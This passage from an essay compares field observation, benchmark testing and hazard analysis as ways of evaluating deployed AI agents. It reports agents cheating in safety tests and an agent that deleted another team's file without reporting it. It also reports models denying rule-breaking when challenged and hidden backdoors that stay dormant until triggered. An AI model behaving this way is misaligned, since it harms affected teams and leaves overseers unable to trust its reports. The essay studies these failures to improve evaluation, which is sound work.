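The interview gave the company a reason to run this test, which it needs in order to know whether P4's team was unusual. The interview also suggests what to count. An analyst who knew only that Team Agent was meant to save time might have measured how quickly threads got a first response, and the agent's own reaction would have improved that figure.

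But some questions start outside the field. In Anthropic's logs, users approved 93% of prompts, which was reason enough to ask whether they were paying attention. Vaid found that the sentence about acceptance had an influence while trying to explain why teams cheated more than lone agents even before the teams had any record to read.

Fieldwork can also be most useful after an experiment. Anthropic's experiment left open whether its testers approved dangerous commands out of habit, trust, confusion or indifference. These explanations call for different remedies. A clearer prompt would help people who don't understand a command, but not those who never read it. Watching a dozen developers at work and asking them about the last command they approved could help a company choose a remedy.

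### What an observer does not see

Fieldwork is particularly weak at comparing models, because a workplace typically uses only one or two at a time. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the security company Gray Swan, compares 20. In December 2026 it showed agents cheating in 0.8% of runs with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% with Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% with Gemini 4 Hydrogen, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

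In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. In a real company, the other team would notice its file was gone but might never connect the loss with the agent.

Suppose an observer watches an agent do 50 tasks and recognizes every cheat. If the agent cheats in 0.8% of tasks, the observer has a 67% chance of seeing no cheating at all. If it cheats in 4.1%, the chance is still 12%. Seeing no cheating therefore wouldn't establish which of these two agents the company has. The observer would soon notice an agent that cheated as often as Gemini 3.8 Flash did in the tests, but by then the company would already have deployed it.

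These rates have wide margins of error. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences in rank mean little. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but sells private evaluations to AI developers. Its scenarios also give agents opportunities to cheat that may be less common in ordinary work. Even so, the difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large to ignore when choosing a model, and interviews at one company would not have revealed it.

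Agents are also hard to observe because they may conceal what they did. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which models had to find a hidden piece of text without breaking set limits. In 475 runs each, GPT-5.4 cheated 14.1% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 cheated 9.1%. Most of the models would not admit it afterwards. According to CyberScoop, models called the rule-breaking "wrong" less than half the time when a user challenged them. An investigator who uses an agent's explanations as evidence, as one might with a human participant, could record a false account. The institute's testers could catch the cheating because they had set the limits and logged every step.

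The catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, and 25 of them involved both overreach and deception. It includes only cases that people discovered, so it can't show how many deceptions went undetected.

Public complaints have the same limitation. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified reports from users, which a language model sorted into categories. Overeagerness accounts for 43.4% of them and hidden backdoors for 0.4%, or 15 reports. Backdoors may be that rare, but they are also harder to notice than overeagerness because they are concealed and do nothing until someone triggers them. If a refund agent paid any claim containing a certain odd phrase, the clerk could work with it for years without finding out. A standard model test would probably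 miss this too, unless the tester happened to use the phrase or could look for triggers inside the model.

### Hazard analysis before deployment

Field researchers can study an arrangement only once it is deployed, so some people may be harmed before the researchers learn anything. Safety engineers have methods for examining an arrangement while it is still a plan. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes one of them, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which engineers have recently begun to apply to advanced AI.

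The analyst first identifies the losses to prevent and the system states that could lead to them, then draws the system as a hierarchy of controllers, which may be people or software. Each controller acts on whatever is below it and receives feedback about the result. For each action, the analyst asks how it could become unsafe. A controller might fail to act, act when it shouldn't, act too early or too late, or stop at the wrong moment. The analyst then works out what could cause each of these.

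At the refund desk, the agent controls payments, the clerk is supposed to correct the agent, and the manager sets the rules for both. One unsafe action is a refusal that the policy does not justify. The clerk can correct such a refusal only if she knows about it, but the drawing would show that she gets no feedback on the 850 requests that the agent settles. An analyst could notice this gap before the first customer applied. The tracing study described earlier found the same gap, but only by comparing the desk before and after the agent's deployment.

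STPA is suited to finding failures in which every component works as designed, and it can reveal hazards that no test of a model would. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies it to AI tools that help engineers with safety analysis. The analysis found hazards in the software around the model, such as unlogged model calls, written rules that change between runs, and reports emailed with unresolved errors. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, concludes that the method can find causes that less structured analysis may miss, and recommends it as a complement to model evaluations.

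However, the result depends on what the drawing includes. It would leave out the clerk's habit of coaching callers to get past the agent, because no designer planned it. P4's colleagues would be hard to include too, since nobody had assigned them to answer calls for help. An analyst who first spent a week with the team could add both, but one who worked only from the organization chart would miss them, however careful the study.

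### Specifying the context and reviewing readiness

Managers may not know what they want to learn from an evaluation. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) proposes settling this before anyone chooses a test. A team collects the concerns of people who will use, manage or be affected by a system, then defines those concerns precisely enough to measure. The team records the definitions in a "Context Brief", which also states whether each question can be answered from the model's outputs or only by observing the deployment.

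Their example is a publicly owned rail operator with 1,000 employees that wants an AI tool to rank job applicants. A manager might ask whether the tool saves staff time or creates rework, which becomes a question about productivity, or whether it shifts liability to frontline workers, which becomes a question about accountability. Testers could check the ranking itself with invented applications, but someone would have to watch busy recruiters or examine their choices to find out whether they just take the names at the top.

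This sorting would have helped with several failures in the table. If Team Agent's developers had asked people beforehand what they valued about their group chat, someone might have mentioned that colleagues answered each other there. But people often notice a habit like this only when it stops. Holmes and colleagues offer an illustration rather than a trial, so there is no evidence yet that organizations with a Context Brief choose better tests.

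Legara, Jose and Martinez (2026) based the readiness review in *Beyond Model Readiness* on two projects in a large public school system. The review checks whether the institution that will receive the system has a workable approval process, suitable data, qualified people to oversee the system, money to maintain it after the pilot, and a clear legal basis. The results help officials decide whether to stop, run a limited pilot or go further.

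One of the projects estimated children's body measurements from photographs so that schools could refer those who might need help. The team had an early model within two months. Collecting data from more schools then took over six additional months, because each site required approval and coordination. The project also needed qualified people who were available to see the children it identified.

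The other project analyzed recordings of children reading aloud to identify those at risk of falling behind. Before any wider use, internal reviewers demanded limits on who could see the risk scores and safeguards against stigmatizing labels. A test of the model's accuracy would not have revealed either issue.

Legara and colleagues do not claim to have validated the review, and the two cases can't test it independently because they helped produce it. The review is best at finding what is missing, such as a budget or a reviewer. It would be less likely to reveal that a qualified reviewer approves almost everything. On paper, for example, Claude Code's users had the authority, information and button they needed.

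### Both methods on one deployment

A fair comparison of field tracing and model tests would use both on the same deployment. Qadri and colleagues interviewed people without testing the model, and Vishwarupe and colleagues tested models without observing a workplace. Among the cases in the table, Sepsis Watch comes closest, because its developers measured how often the score was right and other researchers interviewed the nurses and doctors who used it, but nobody designed those studies to compare the two methods.

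A company could compare field tracing with model tests by having two teams work separately and share results only at the end. One would test the agent, with its scaffold and simulated colleagues, and the other would spend the same budget on observation and interviews. Each would submit a dated list of failures, and a third group would check which were real. Suppose the testers found 10 real failures and the field researchers found 12, with 4 on both lists. The company would then know of 18 failures, including 8 that only fieldwork had found and 6 that only testing had found.

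Ecologists use a similar overlap to estimate how many animals they have not seen. Applied here, their formula gives 10 × 12 / 4 = 30 failures in total, which would leave 12 that neither team had found. But the formula assumes that being on one list doesn't change a failure's chance of being on the other. That is doubtful because testers are better at catching a rare cheat and field researchers are better at noticing an unanswered request. If each method tends to miss what the other finds, the overlap will be small and the estimate of 30 too high. Failures that both methods miss, such as a backdoor that nobody has triggered, would bias the estimate downward.
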